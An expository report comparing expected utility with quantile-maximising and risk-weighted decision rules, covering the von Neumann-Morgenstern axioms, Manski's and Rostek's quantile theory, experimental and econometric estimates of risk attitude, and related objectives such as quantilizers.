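# Quantile and risk-weighted objectives as alternatives to expected utility

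## Expected utility and the assumptions its rivals give up

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent chooses when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. It assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number for how much the agent values that outcome. The agent picks the option with the highest average utility, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Machina (2008), in *Expected Utility Hypothesis*, described it as still the leading economic model of choice under uncertainty, despite evidence that people may systematically depart from it. Some rival theories rank options by a single point in the range of outcomes, such as the median or the value that the agent reaches in the best quarter of cases. Others still use an average but let an outcome's weight depend on whether it is among the better or the worse ones.

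Some of these rules disagree when an agent must choose between 50 for sure and a 26% chance of 100, with nothing otherwise. An agent that maximises expected value takes the 50, because the bet's expected value is 0.26 × 100 = 26. A median maximiser also takes the 50, because the bet pays nothing in 74% of cases and so has a median of 0. A top-quartile maximiser ranks options by their 0.75-quantile, the smallest value x for which the chance of getting x or less is at least 75%. The bet has only a 74% chance of paying 0 or less, so its 0.75-quantile is 100, and this agent takes the bet. If the chance of winning were 25%, it would take the 50.

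The first two agents agree here for different reasons. If the prize rises from 100 to 1,000, the expected-value maximiser switches to the bet, which now pays 260 on average. The median maximiser stays with the 50 because the bet is still more likely than not to pay nothing.

### Lotteries and the axioms

A lottery is an option in its barest form: a list of possible outcomes, each with a probability. The bet above is the lottery {100, 0.26; 0, 0.74}. A utility function u gives every outcome a number, and a higher number to an outcome the agent prefers. The expected utility of a lottery L with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ is then

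EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Expected value is expected utility with u(x) = x. When the outcomes are numbers, a lottery has a distribution function F, where F(x) is the chance of getting x or less. For the bet, F is 0 below zero, 0.74 from 0 up to just under 100, and 1 from 100 on. Expected utility depends on all of F, while a quantile is the smallest x at which F(x) is at least a chosen probability.

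Why should a rational agent care about the average in particular? The usual answer goes through axioms, which are conditions on preferences that mention neither averages nor utilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the first influential set in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists them in a modern form:

- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
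- **Transitivity.** If L₁ is at least as good as L₂, and L₂ at least as good as L₃, then L₁ is at least as good as L₃.
- **Continuity.** If L₂ lies between L₁ and L₃ in the ranking, then some mixture of L₁ and L₃ is exactly as good as L₂.
- **Independence.** L₁ is at least as good as L₂ if and only if a mixture of L₁ with any third lottery is at least as good as a mixture of L₂ with that same lottery in the same proportion.

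By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expectation of some utility function. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026) formalised the proof in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*.

An example with the outcomes 0, 50 and 100 shows how utilities are derived from preferences. The worst outcome gets utility 0 and the best gets utility 1. By continuity, there is some chance of 100 (and otherwise nothing) that the agent finds exactly as good as 50 for sure. If that chance is 70%, then u(50) = 0.7. In a lottery with an even chance of 50 or nothing, independence lets us replace the 50 with the equally good 70% chance of 100 without changing the lottery's rank. The lottery is therefore as good as a 35% chance of 100. Every lottery over these outcomes is equivalent in this way to some chance of the best one, and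 that chance is its expected utility. The agent doesn't need to calculate anything, because the utilities only summarize its preferences. Only the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

### The case for independence

That argument depends mainly on independence, the axiom that the rules in this report reject. Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated it, but their 1944 axioms assume it implicitly. Those axioms apply the mixing of probabilities to whole classes of equally good lotteries, which makes sense only if swapping a lottery for an equally good one never changes the rank of a mixture that contains it. Fishburn and Wakker traced the confusion that followed in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the condition explicitly in 1950.

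The intuitive case for the independence axiom is that a possibility common to both options should not decide between them. The branches of a lottery are mutually exclusive, so what would have happened in one cannot improve or spoil what happens in another. The principle would be a bad one for ordinary goods, which people can have together. A left shoe, for example, is worth more to someone who also has the right one. The economist Paul Samuelson hesitated over the axiom until 1950 and, by his own account, accepted it after much brooding over the words "mutually exclusive".

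That argument is good for outcomes but less clearly so for lotteries, because a lottery's minimum, median and spread depend on all its branches at once. The dispute is mainly about whether an agent may reasonably care about those properties too.

The sure-thing principle is the counterpart of independence for acts. An act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and the agent supplies its own probabilities for the states. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) illustrates the principle with a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he buys without knowing which. Savage treated this as an informal idea and drew formal postulates from it. The name now usually refers to the postulate that if two acts have the same result in some states, changing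 that shared result does not change the preference between them. Fishburn and Wakker show that for lotteries with known probabilities this amounts to independence.

The opening choice can illustrate a violation. The agent chooses either the sure 50 or the 26% bet, and a ball is drawn from an urn holding 60 white balls and 40 black ones. If the ball is white, the agent gets what it chose. If the ball is black, the agent gets a fixed amount regardless of its choice. Each cell below lists the value of choosing the 50, followed by the value of choosing the bet.

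| Situation | Expected value | Median | 0.75-quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct choice, no urn | 50 / 26 | 50 / 0 | 50 / 100 |
| Urn, black pays 0 | 30 / 15.6 | 50 / 0 | 50 / 0 |
| Urn, black pays 100 | 70 / 55.6 | 50 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

The expected-value maximiser chooses the 50 every time, and the gap of 14.4 between its two options is the same whatever the black balls pay. The top-quartile maximiser takes the bet in the direct choice, takes the 50 when black pays nothing, and is indifferent when black pays 100. The median maximiser does the reverse of what the businessman does. If it knew the ball was white, it would take the 50, and if it knew the ball was black, it would be indifferent. But when it doesn't know the colour and black pays 100, it prefers the bet, because the bet then pays 100 in 55.6% of cases.

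### Dominance

Almost every rival theory still requires an agent to prefer an option that has first-order stochastic dominance over another. An option dominates another in this sense if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Equivalently, its distribution function F is nowhere higher than the other's and somewhere lower. For example, a 27% chance of 100 dominates a 26% chance of 100 if both options otherwise give nothing.

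It is hard to see why anyone would prefer the smaller chance of the better outcome. More importantly, cautious and reckless agents can agree on this if they rank the outcomes the same way. Savage thought that much of dominance's appeal to British and American statisticians came from such agreement.

His version works state by state: if one act's result is at least as good as another's in every state, and better in some state that the agent considers possible, the first act is better. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, report a widely held view that this is essentially uncontroversial, while the formal sure-thing postulate is the most contentious requirement on choice under uncertainty. They add that state-wise dominance presupposes that outcomes keep the same ranking in every state. Savage had seen that this ranking can change, since someone going on a picnic may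 prefer a new bathing suit to a tennis racket until she learns that there will be no water nearby. He responded by describing the outcomes more fully, for example as a swim with friends or an afternoon on a shadeless beach holding a racket.

Deriving stochastic dominance from state-wise dominance requires assuming that only the probabilities of the outcomes matter. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) calls this assumption the reduction principle. Suppose one ticket is drawn from 100, and one option pays a prize on 27 tickets while another pays the same prize on 26 different tickets. Neither option is better in every state. Under the reduction principle, renumbering the tickets changes nothing, so we can treat the second option as paying on 26 of the first option's 27 tickets. The first option then dominates state-wise.

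### Two reasons for refusing a gamble

An expected-utility maximiser can dislike risk only through the shape of its utility function. Suppose it prefers one cup of coffee to a coin flip between two cups and none. Then u(1) > ½u(0) + ½u(2), which rearranges to u(1) − u(0) > u(2) − u(1), so the first cup must add more utility than the second. In general, an agent that prefers the average of a gamble to the gamble itself must have a concave utility function, one that flattens as the amount grows. With u(x) = √x, a coin flip between 0 and 100 has an expected utility of 5, the same as a certain 25, so the agent would trade the flip for any certain amount above 25.

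The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the coffee example to show what a curved utility function leaves out. One person loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than one cup. Another enjoys the second cup as much as the first, but wants a guaranteed minimum and would give up that guarantee only for a very valuable upside. Both refuse the coin flip. The curved utility function captures the first person's reason but misdescribes the second's, because she values the cups equally and dislikes gambling with them.

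Defenders of expected utility reply that utility is whatever set of numbers represents the agent's preferences as maximizing an expectation. On this reading, utility does not measure enjoyment, and the theory makes no claim about the agent's reasons that could be wrong. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak answers that the reasons still matter, because a wrong account of them implies other preferences that the agent may not have. Her evidence is the Allais paradox and Rabin's calibration theorem, two results in which plausible attitudes to risk fit no plausible utility function.

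A single choice rarely reveals which rule an agent follows, but the same test distinguishes a convex utility function, one that steepens, from a quantile rule. With u(x) = x², the opening bet has an expected utility of 0.26 × 10,000 = 2,600, against 2,500 for the sure 50, so this agent takes the bet, as the top-quartile maximiser does. When the choice is moved to the urn whose black balls pay nothing, the agent with convex utility still prefers the bet, by 1,560 to 1,500, but the top-quartile maximiser now prefers the 50.

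### Plans over time

An agent is time-inconsistent if it prefers a plan at the start but later prefers to abandon it, though nothing unforeseen has happened. The median maximiser is an example when black balls pay 100. Before the draw it plans to take the bet, but once a white ball comes up it wants the 50. Suppose someone offers it 60 to stay out of the game. A naive agent, which does not foresee its change of preference, refuses because it values its plan at 100, then takes the 50 if a white ball comes up. A sophisticated agent foresees the change, values the game at only 50, and accepts the 60. A committed agent refuses the 60 and binds itself to the bet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that agents who do not maximise expected utility must either be inconsistent over time or let something besides consequences guide them.

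### What each family drops

Some rivals keep independence and give up a different axiom. Theories of incommensurable goods usually drop completeness, and theories of infinite value drop continuity. Other rivals reject independence but keep much of expected utility analysis. Machina showed in *Expected utility analysis without independence axiom* (1982) that its basic tools require only that preferences over probability distributions be smooth.

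Rank-dependent rules weight each outcome according to both its probability and its rank. They keep completeness, transitivity and continuity, but require independence only among acts that order the states in the same way from worst to best. The acts in the urn example do not meet this condition, because a black ball is among the worst draws when it pays 0 and among the best when it pays 100. Wakker's (1996) *The sure-thing principle and the comonotonic sure-thing principle* showed that the difference between the full principle and this restricted one is exactly what separates expected utility from the rank-dependent models. Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is one of these models. Theorists developed most of the alternatives to describe how people do choose, according to Fishburn and Wakker, whereas Buchak offers hers as an account of how a rational agent may choose.

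Tail averages, such as the mean outcome in the best quarter of cases, also drop independence and weaken dominance. An agent that maximises the mean of its best quarter prefers the bet in the direct choice. It is indifferent when black pays 100, because both options then pay 100 throughout the best quarter, although the option with the sure 50 has the higher minimum payoff.

Quantile maximisers give up the most. They satisfy completeness and transitivity, since they assign one number to every option, but they violate both independence and continuity. Continuity fails because the 0.75-quantile of a bet that pays either 100 or nothing is always 0 or 100, so no probability of winning makes the bet as good as a certain 50. Dominance holds only in a weak form, since the better option never has the lower quantile but the two can tie. For example, a median maximiser is indifferent between a 1% and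 a 49% chance of 100.

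## Maximising a quantile: definition, axioms and evidence

A quantile maximiser ranks options by their τ-quantile, for a fixed τ between 0 and 1. The τ-quantile, written Q_τ(F), is the smallest x for which F(x) ≥ τ, where F(x) is the probability of getting x or less. Consider a lottery that pays 0 with probability 10%, 40 with probability 50%, 70 with probability 30% and 100 with probability 10%. The chance of getting 40 or less is 60%, and the chance of getting 70 or less is 90%. The lottery is therefore worth 0 to an agent whose τ is at most 0.1, 40 if τ is above 0.1 and up to 0.6, 70 if τ is above 0.6 and up to 0.9, and 100 if τ is higher. The economist Charles Manski was the first to study this as a general rule of choice. His *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (1986) worked out its main properties, and a journal version followed in 1988.

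The extreme values of τ give two older rules. At τ = 1 the agent ranks options by their best possible outcome, which is called maximax. At τ = 0 the definition needs a small change, because every number x satisfies F(x) ≥ 0 and there is no smallest one. *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek, 2010) uses the worst possible outcome instead, which gives maximin. Both rules ignore probabilities, except for whether an outcome is possible. Rostek repeats the usual objection that a maximin agent would never invest or drive. For τ between 0 and 1, the agent still judges an option by a single outcome, but the probabilities determine which one.

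### Only the order of outcomes matters

If we rescale all outcomes with an increasing function m, such as the square root, the quantile is rescaled in the same way, so Q_τ(m(X)) = m(Q_τ(X)). This holds for the square root because a payoff is at most x exactly when its square root is at most √x. The option with the higher quantile before the rescaling therefore still has the higher one afterwards. Manski proved this for every strictly increasing function, which means that a quantile maximiser's utility function only ranks the outcomes. An expected-utility maximiser's choice can also depend on the scale. The agent with u(x) = x² took the 26% chance of 100 over a sure 50, but an agent with u(x) = √x takes the 50, which has an expected utility of 7.07 compared with 2.6 for the gamble.

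This is useful when outcomes can be ranked but the distances between them can't be measured. Rostek's examples include careers, grades from A to F, and online ratings. Suppose a student can take a course that gives a 40% chance of an A and a 60% chance of a D, or a course that gives a C for sure. If we score the grades from A to D as 4, 3, 2 and 1, the risky course has the higher average, 2.2 against 2. If we score them as 4, 3.5, 3 and 1, the safe course has the higher average, 3 against 2.2. Both scorings respect the order of the grades, and we can't tell from the grades which scoring is right. Under either scoring, a median maximiser takes the safe course and a top-quartile maximiser takes the risky one.

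Quantiles also exist for distributions with no finite average. For example, a game that pays 2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, has an infinite expected value but a median of 2.

The same property makes the rule unsuitable for some problems. Rostek warns that quantile maximisation captures no preference for diversification and should not be used where the spread of outcomes is a concern. The rule also requires outcomes to be ranked. In *Implicit quantile preferences of the Fed and the Taylor rule*, Montes-Rojas, Toledo and colleagues (2025) apply it to a central bank that cares about both inflation and output. Pairs of inflation and output have no natural order, so the bank needs a utility function that weighs inflation against output before it can take a quantile.

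### What the theorems establish

Manski proved that quantile maximisers' choices depend only on the order of outcomes, that they never rank a dominated option above the one that dominates it, and that their tolerance for risk rises with τ. He did not derive the rule from axioms. He also studied a related rule, which he called utility mass. Under this rule the agent fixes a target and maximises the chance of exceeding it, rather than fixing a probability and maximising the level. With a target of 60, this agent prefers a 26% chance of 100 to a certain 50. The economist Kenneth Arrow had noted in 1951 that this rule is a case of expected utility, with a utility of 1 above the target and 0 elsewhere. It therefore satisfies independence, unlike the quantile rule.

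Christopher Chambers showed in 2009, as Rostek reports it, that quantiles are essentially the only rules that both depend on the order of outcomes alone and respect weak first-order stochastic dominance. A lottery with two outcomes shows why. Suppose an agent that uses only the order of outcomes finds some chance of 100, and otherwise nothing, as good as 30 for sure. An increasing rescaling can leave 0 and 100 in place but move 30 to 60. The lottery is unchanged, so the agent must also find it as good as 60 for sure, which is impossible if it prefers 60 to 30. The same argument rules out every amount except 0 and 100, so if every lottery is as good as some certain amount, this one must be worth 0 or 100. By dominance, raising the chance of winning can only move its value up, from 0 to 100. If the jump comes at a 25% chance, the agent's τ is 0.75.

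*Portfolio Selection in Quantile Decision Models* (de Castro, Galvao and colleagues, 2020) credits the properties of monotonicity, ordinal covariance (the rescaling property above) and continuity to Chambers. This continuity must be a different condition from the von Neumann-Morgenstern continuity axiom, because quantile choice violates that axiom.

Rostek worked in Savage's framework, in which the agent supplies its own probabilities. She gave five conditions on choices among acts that characterise an agent with a fixed τ and a probability for every event. Under her central axiom, every act has a pivotal event. Changing the act's outcomes outside that event does not affect any preference, as long as outcomes better than the pivotal outcome stay better and worse ones stay worse.

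The hard part was recovering the agent's probabilities from its choices. Savage's method is to see which of two events the agent would rather bet on. This fails for a median maximiser, who finds a bet on a 10% event and a bet on a 40% event equally worthless. In such bets, the agent treats every event as either impossible or certain. Telling the two events apart takes a richer comparison. If both bets also pay on a separate event with a 15% chance, one wins in 25% of cases and the other in 55%, and the median maximiser prefers the second. Rostek proved that choices determine the agent's probabilities uniquely whenever τ is strictly between 0 and 1. When τ is 0 or 1, they determine only which events the agent considers possible.

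Rostek's theorem requires infinitely many states, because its probabilities allow any event to be split in any proportion. Luciano de Castro and Antonio Galvao later axiomatised quantile choice for a finite set of states, according to the portfolio paper by de Castro and colleagues. Their *Static and Dynamic Quantile Preferences* (2022) covers both single choices and choices over time, according to Montes-Rojas and colleagues.

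None of these results shows that a rational agent should maximise a quantile. Manski presented his two rules as possible modes of rational behaviour alongside expected utility and did not claim they were better. Chambers's theorem is the strongest argument for quantiles, but only for someone who already has a reason to use only the order of outcomes. That reason is good for letter grades but much weaker for money or lives, where the agent would be ignoring what it knows about how far apart the outcomes are.

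### τ as the measure of risk attitude

Since the curvature of the utility function makes no difference to a quantile maximiser's choices, its caution depends entirely on τ.

Compare a steady option with a wide one:

| Option | Payoffs and probabilities | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 40 (25%), 50 (50%), 60 (25%) | 50 | 50 |
| Wide | 0 (40%), 50 (20%), 80 (40%) | 42 | 50 |

The wide option is more likely than the steady one to end below any given level under 50, and more likely to end above any given level from 50 up to 80. An agent with τ of 0.4 or less prefers the steady option, and an agent with τ above 0.6 prefers the wide one. Between those values the agent is indifferent, because both options have a quantile of 50.

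The wide option is a quantile-preserving spread of the steady one. Haim Mendelson introduced this notion in 1987. In general, Y is a quantile-preserving spread of X if the two share some quantile q, F_Y(t) ≥ F_X(t) for every t below q, and F_Y(t) ≤ F_X(t) for every t at or above q. Expected utility theory's analogue, the mean-preserving spread, compares only options with equal means, so it cannot rank the two options in the table.

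Manski counted one option as riskier than another if their distribution functions cross once, with the safer option's function starting lower and ending higher. He proved that if an agent with a given τ weakly prefers the riskier of two such options, so does every agent with a higher τ. His criterion is slightly looser than Mendelson's because it does not require a shared quantile. As Manski noticed, it also has the odd result that two different certain amounts each count as riskier than the other.

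This measure of risk attitude is global, in that a quantile maximiser with a higher τ is at least as willing to take risks in every comparison of this kind. The order of two expected-utility maximisers can change from one comparison to another if one's utility function is concave where the other's is convex. The measure also has no natural point of neutrality. We can call the median neutral for convenience, but Manski saw no compelling theoretical reason to do so.

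τ can also be understood as a penalty on wrong predictions. Suppose the agent must summarise a lottery with one number, and the penalty is 1 − τ for each unit of overprediction and τ for each unit of underprediction. The τ-quantile minimises the expected penalty. For a top-quartile maximiser (τ = 0.75), the penalty for predicting too little is three times the penalty for predicting too much. If this agent predicts 0 for a 26% chance of 100, the expected penalty is 0.26 × 0.75 × 100 = 19.5. If it predicts 100, the expected penalty is 0.74 × 0.25 × 100 = 18.5, so 100 is the better summary. Similarly, the mean minimises the expected squared error.

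A lower τ can lead an agent to do more. Manski applied the rule to a search problem in which an agent pays a fixed cost for each draw from a distribution and keeps the best result. If draws are uniform between 0 and 100 and each costs 5, the τ-quantile of the net payoff from n draws is 100 × τ^(1/n) − 5n. The best number of draws is five for τ = 0.25, three for τ = 0.5 (the median) and two for τ = 0.75. An agent with a high τ stops early because it counts on doing well with few draws, while an agent with a low τ pays for extra draws to protect against a poor result.

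### Failures of independence and dominance

A median maximiser prefers 1 for sure to a 40% chance of 2, since the bet most likely pays nothing. Suppose each option is mixed half and half with a sure 2. The first mixture pays 1 or 2 with equal probability, so its median is 1. The second pays 2 with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70%, so its median is 2. The agent's preference has reversed, which violates independence. The reversal does not depend on the exact tie in the first mixture, since the medians are still 1 and 2 if the sure 2 makes up 45% of each mixture.

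The example also shows that we cannot evaluate a compound lottery one stage at a time. Taken alone, the 40% chance of 2 has a median of 0. If we replace it with 0 inside the second mixture, the mixture becomes an even chance of 2 or 0, which has a median of 0, although the original mixture has a median of 2. Expected values do not have this problem, since the average of the branches' averages is the overall average. Manski noted this as a practical disadvantage of quantiles. It also makes quantile agents prone to abandoning their plans. Recursive versions of the theory avoid this problem by applying the quantile afresh at each stage.

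Quantile maximisation violates dominance less severely. Manski showed that when one option dominates another, the agent strictly prefers the better option only if its chance of paying no more than the worse option's τ-quantile is below τ. This is why a median maximiser is indifferent between a 1% and a 49% chance of 100. The better bet still pays 0 in 51% of cases, which is not below 50%. Manski considered this a defect and said the rule's indifference classes were too large to be reasonable.

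He repairs this by breaking ties with further quantiles. The agent compares medians first, then perhaps 0.75-quantiles, then 0.9-quantiles, and so on in a fixed order. The 0.75-quantile is 100 for the 49% bet and 0 for the 1% bet, so the agent prefers the 49% bet. A short list would still leave some dominated options tied with better ones. For example, no quantile at or below 0.98 distinguishes a 1% chance of winning 100 from a 2% chance. To guarantee a strict preference for the dominant option, the sequence must include enough quantiles to distinguish any two distributions. A sequence that includes every fraction between 0 and 1 would do this.

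The refined rule still uses only the order of outcomes. It is lexicographic, meaning that later comparisons matter only when all earlier ones are tied, so the smallest advantage in the median outweighs any advantage elsewhere. The refinement removes the indifference but preserves the agent's original strict preferences, including the reversal that violates independence.

### Four objectives with similar names

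Quantile maximisation is easy to confuse with three other procedures that also involve a top share. The upper-tail mean is the average outcome in a given top share of cases. A quantile of expected values is used when an agent has several models that give different probabilities. The agent calculates an option's expected value under each model, then takes a quantile of those values. The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, ranks actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top share.

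The four options below show how they differ. All models give the same predictions for A, B and C. For D, two of four equally credible models give a zero chance of winning and the other two give 30%, so the overall chance is 15%.

| Option | Expected value | 0.75-quantile of outcomes | Mean of best quarter | 0.75-quantile of models' expected values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 50 for sure | **50** | 50 | 50 | 50 |
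| B: 26% chance of 100 | 26 | **100** | 100 | 26 |
| C: 4% chance of 1,000 | 40 | 0 | **160** | 40 |
| D: disputed chance of 200 | 30 | 0 | 120 | **60** |

Each rule picks a different option. The top-quartile maximiser takes B because B's chance of winning just exceeds 25%, and it would still take B if C paid a million. The agent that maximises the upper-tail mean takes C because it also considers the size of the prize. C has a 4% chance of paying 1,000, which averages 160 over the best 25% of cases. The agent that uses a quantile of expected values is optimistic about which model is true but neutral about chance within each model. It takes D because D has an expected value of 60 under half the models.

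A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility, but samples from a top fraction of them instead of always taking the best. It doesn't use quantiles of outcomes. If utility equals money and each of the four options starts with a probability of 25%, a quantilizer that keeps the top half picks A or C with equal probability. It never picks B, the quantile maximiser's choice, because B has the lowest expected value. Sampling limits how strongly the agent can favour any single action. Keeping the top half can at most double an action's starting probability, and keeping the top tenth can multiply it by at most ten. An action that is rare under the starting distribution therefore stays fairly rare, even if its estimated utility is enormous.

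### Do people maximise quantiles?

The main experimental evidence comes from *Do People Maximize Quantiles?* (de Castro, Galvao and colleagues, 2020). In the experiment, 61 undergraduates at the University of Arizona each made 242 choices between two lotteries. Lottery A paid $6 or $10. Lottery B paid $2 or $16 in half of the choices, and $2 or $24 in the other half. The probability of the lower payoff in each lottery varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gave 121 combinations for each set of payoffs.

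Raising the top prize from $16 to $24 leaves the order of the four payoffs unchanged, so a quantile maximiser should choose exactly as before, while an expected-utility maximiser should choose B more often. As a group, the participants chose B more often when the prize was $24.

The researchers then fitted two models to each participant's choices: expected utility with u(x) = x^γ, and quantile maximisation with an unknown τ. Both models have one free parameter and allow for some random error. The researchers classed a participant as a quantile maximiser if the quantile model correctly predicted more of their choices than expected utility did. This gave 19, 21 or 25 quantile maximisers out of 61 (31% to 41%), depending on the cut-off for turning predicted probabilities into predicted choices. Expected utility did better for 35 to 40 participants, and the rest were ties. The average estimate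 of τ was 0.42, which is slightly more cautious than maximising the median.

These classifications rest on small margins. At the middle cut-off, the two models' average success rates differed by only 0.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. When τ and γ were estimated separately for the two prizes, τ hardly changed, while γ fell from 0.96 to 0.77 for women and from 1.04 to 0.86 for men. The quantile model predicts a stable τ, but de Castro and colleagues point out that people whose choices do not respond to the larger prize would produce the same pattern, and they may be paying little attention to it.

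In the second part of the experiment, participants chose a rule for a computer to follow on their behalf. Three were expected-utility rules, which maximised the average of earnings, their square root or their square. The other three were quantile rules, which maximised the amount that the participant had at least a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of earning. Over eight rounds with different payoffs, quantile rules received between 38% and 56% of the choices. Nineteen participants chose quantile rules in at least five rounds, while 29 chose expected-utility rules that often. Ten chose quantile rules in at least seven rounds, and 12 chose expected-utility rules in at least seven.

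Half of the rules on the menu were quantile rules, so picking at random would make many participants look like quantile maximisers. A participant who did so would have a 36% chance of choosing quantile rules in at least five of the eight rounds. About 22 of the 61 participants would therefore reach five rounds by chance, more than the 19 who did in the experiment. The number who chose quantile rules in at least seven rounds is better evidence, because chance would produce only about two such people and the experiment had 10. Some people do seem to prefer quantile rules consistently when someone explains them, but they are closer to a sixth of the sample than to half.

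The paper's abstract reports that quantiles work better for 30% to 50% of participants, and the portfolio paper by de Castro and colleagues repeats that range. The highest count in the main results is 27 of 61 participants (44%), from a version of the rule-choice test that leaves out one round and requires only four quantile choices out of seven. About 30 would meet that threshold by choosing at random. The researchers also compare quantiles with only one simple form of expected utility, and they acknowledge that a model that weights probabilities might fit many of the same participants better.

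### Estimates from households and the Federal Reserve

Later work estimates τ from economic data. *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (Liu, de Castro and Galvao, 2026) models households that decide each period how much to save and which assets to hold. If a household chooses optimally, the return on each asset it holds, adjusted for the household's impatience and consumption growth, has a τ-quantile of 1. One asset is not enough to estimate τ, because a different τ could fit the same returns with a different degree of impatience. Two assets make estimation possible because a single τ has to satisfy both conditions.

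They applied the method to 525 American households between 2005 and 2009, using financial assets and total assets as the two assets. The estimate of τ was 0.402 (95% confidence interval 0.342 to 0.463). This is close to the average of 0.42 in the student experiment, but it calls for caution because the same fit put the discount factor at 1.197 (confidence interval 1.050 to 1.345), and the model assumes a value below 1. The discount factor measures how much households value next period's utility relative to this period's, so taken literally, the estimate means that these households care more about the future than about the present. The model may therefore be misdescribing their saving. The method also assumes that households maximise a quantile, so it can be used to find the τ that fits best but not to test whether they maximise a quantile at all.

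Montes-Rojas and colleagues estimate a separate τ for the Federal Reserve in each quarter from the end of 1954 to mid-2025. They assume that the Fed dislikes deviations of inflation and output from target, as well as sudden changes in interest rates. Using an estimated model of the economy, they calculate the optimal interest rate for each τ from 0.01 to 0.99, then select the τ whose optimal rate is closest to the actual rate. The estimated τ is high in most quarters, which they interpret as a dovish Fed, relatively unconcerned about bad outcomes. It drops in several periods of rising rates, including the fight against inflation around 1980.

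This procedure returns a τ for every quarter however badly the model fits, so anything else that moves interest rates can show up as a change in risk attitude. Another weak point is the model of the economy, in which higher interest rates precede slightly higher inflation, a common statistical artefact when a central bank raises rates because it expects inflation. Montes-Rojas and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a causal estimate, yet they treat it as the effect of policy when they calculate the best interest rate. They do not report a more demanding test, which would hold τ fixed for the whole period and compare the resulting recommended rates with those of expected utility. The same equations produce the expected-utility rates if we replace the quantile of the shocks with their mean of zero.

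## What a quantile maximiser ignores in a single choice

A quantile maximiser judges an option by a single outcome, so it ignores how bad the worse outcomes are and how good the better ones are. Suppose an agent that maximises the 0.75-quantile can take 100 for sure, or a gamble with a 26% chance of 101 and a 74% chance of losing a million. The chance of losing is just under 75%, so the gamble's 0.75-quantile is 101 and the agent takes the gamble. An expected-utility maximiser would do this only if the step from 100 to 101 mattered nearly three times as much to it as the fall from 100 to minus a million.

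If two percentage points of probability move from the gain to the loss, the 0.75-quantile drops from 101 to minus a million, and the agent now prefers the sure 100. The gamble's expected value changes far less, from about −740,000 to −760,000.

When the alternative is a sure amount s, a gamble's τ-quantile is above s exactly when its chance of paying s or less is below τ. The agent therefore takes any gamble with a better than 1 − τ chance of beating s, whatever the stakes. Here is how three quantile maximisers choose between a sure 100 and each of four gambles:

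| Gamble | Expected value | τ = 0.25 | Median | τ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% chance of 101, 74% chance of losing a million | −739,974 | refuses | refuses | takes |
| 24% chance of 101, 76% chance of losing a million | −759,976 | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| 76% chance of 101, 24% chance of losing a million | −239,923 | takes | takes | takes |
| 70% chance of a million, 30% chance of 99 | 700,030 | refuses | takes | takes |

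Even the cautious agent with τ = 0.25 accepts a 24% chance of losing a million for a gain of 1. It refuses a 70% chance of a million if the other 30% would leave it 1 worse off. Lowering τ further reduces the chance of ruin the agent will accept, but makes it ignore more of the good outcomes. At τ = 0.01, it still accepts a 0.9% chance of ruin for a gain of 1, and it turns down a 98% chance of a million if the other 2% would leave it with 99.

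### Quantiles of expected values

An agent can avoid the gamble on ruin by using a quantile of the models' expected values instead of a quantile of outcomes. The odds of the 26% gamble are the same in every model, so its expected value is about −740,000 in each, and the top quartile of those expected values is also about −740,000. The agent therefore refuses the gamble, as an expected-value maximiser would.

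The same problem arises when the models disagree. Suppose an agent maximises the 75th percentile of expected value across ten equally credible models. Seven models give the first option an expected value of −1,000 and three give it 11, while all ten give a second option 10. Because only 70% of the models put the first option at −1,000, its 75th percentile is 11, and the agent chooses it even though its average across the models is −696.7.

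This agent favours the options it understands least. If the models' expected values for an option follow a bell curve, the upper quartile lies about 0.67 standard deviations above their average. An option with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 10 is then worth 11.7 to the agent, more than a well-understood option worth 10. If research confirms the average of 5 and halves the standard deviation, the value falls to 8.4 and the agent switches, even though the research found nothing bad about the option. *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking* (2024) connects wishful thinking to a related objective, maximising the upper-tail mean.

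Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns which actions earn reward, also separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes the risk from chance within a model from the risk of having the wrong model, and argues that the second matters more for learning. Some of this work uses a low quantile across models. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) looks for the policy with the highest return that can be guaranteed with high confidence, which makes catastrophic failure less likely when the model is wrong. One way to find such a policy is to choose the one that does best under the worst model in a set that probably contains the true one. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that larger sets give more conservative policies.

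A low quantile has the opposite bias. If one option is worth 1,000 under seven models and 9 under three others, an agent that maximises the 0.25-quantile still prefers an option worth 10 under all ten.

### When an upper quantile is a sound objective

An upper quantile works well when an agent makes many attempts and keeps only the best. In the earlier choice between a certain 50 and a 26% chance of 100, an agent that can try the bet three times and keep the best result has a 59.5% chance of ending with 100. Its expected result is 59.5, so even an expected-value maximiser takes the bet. In general, the median of the best of n independent attempts equals the 0.5^(1/n)-quantile of a single attempt. That is the 0.79-quantile for three attempts and the 0.93-quantile for ten. But if each failure subtracts 5 from the total, the three attempts have a net expected value of 48.4, so the certain 50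 is better.

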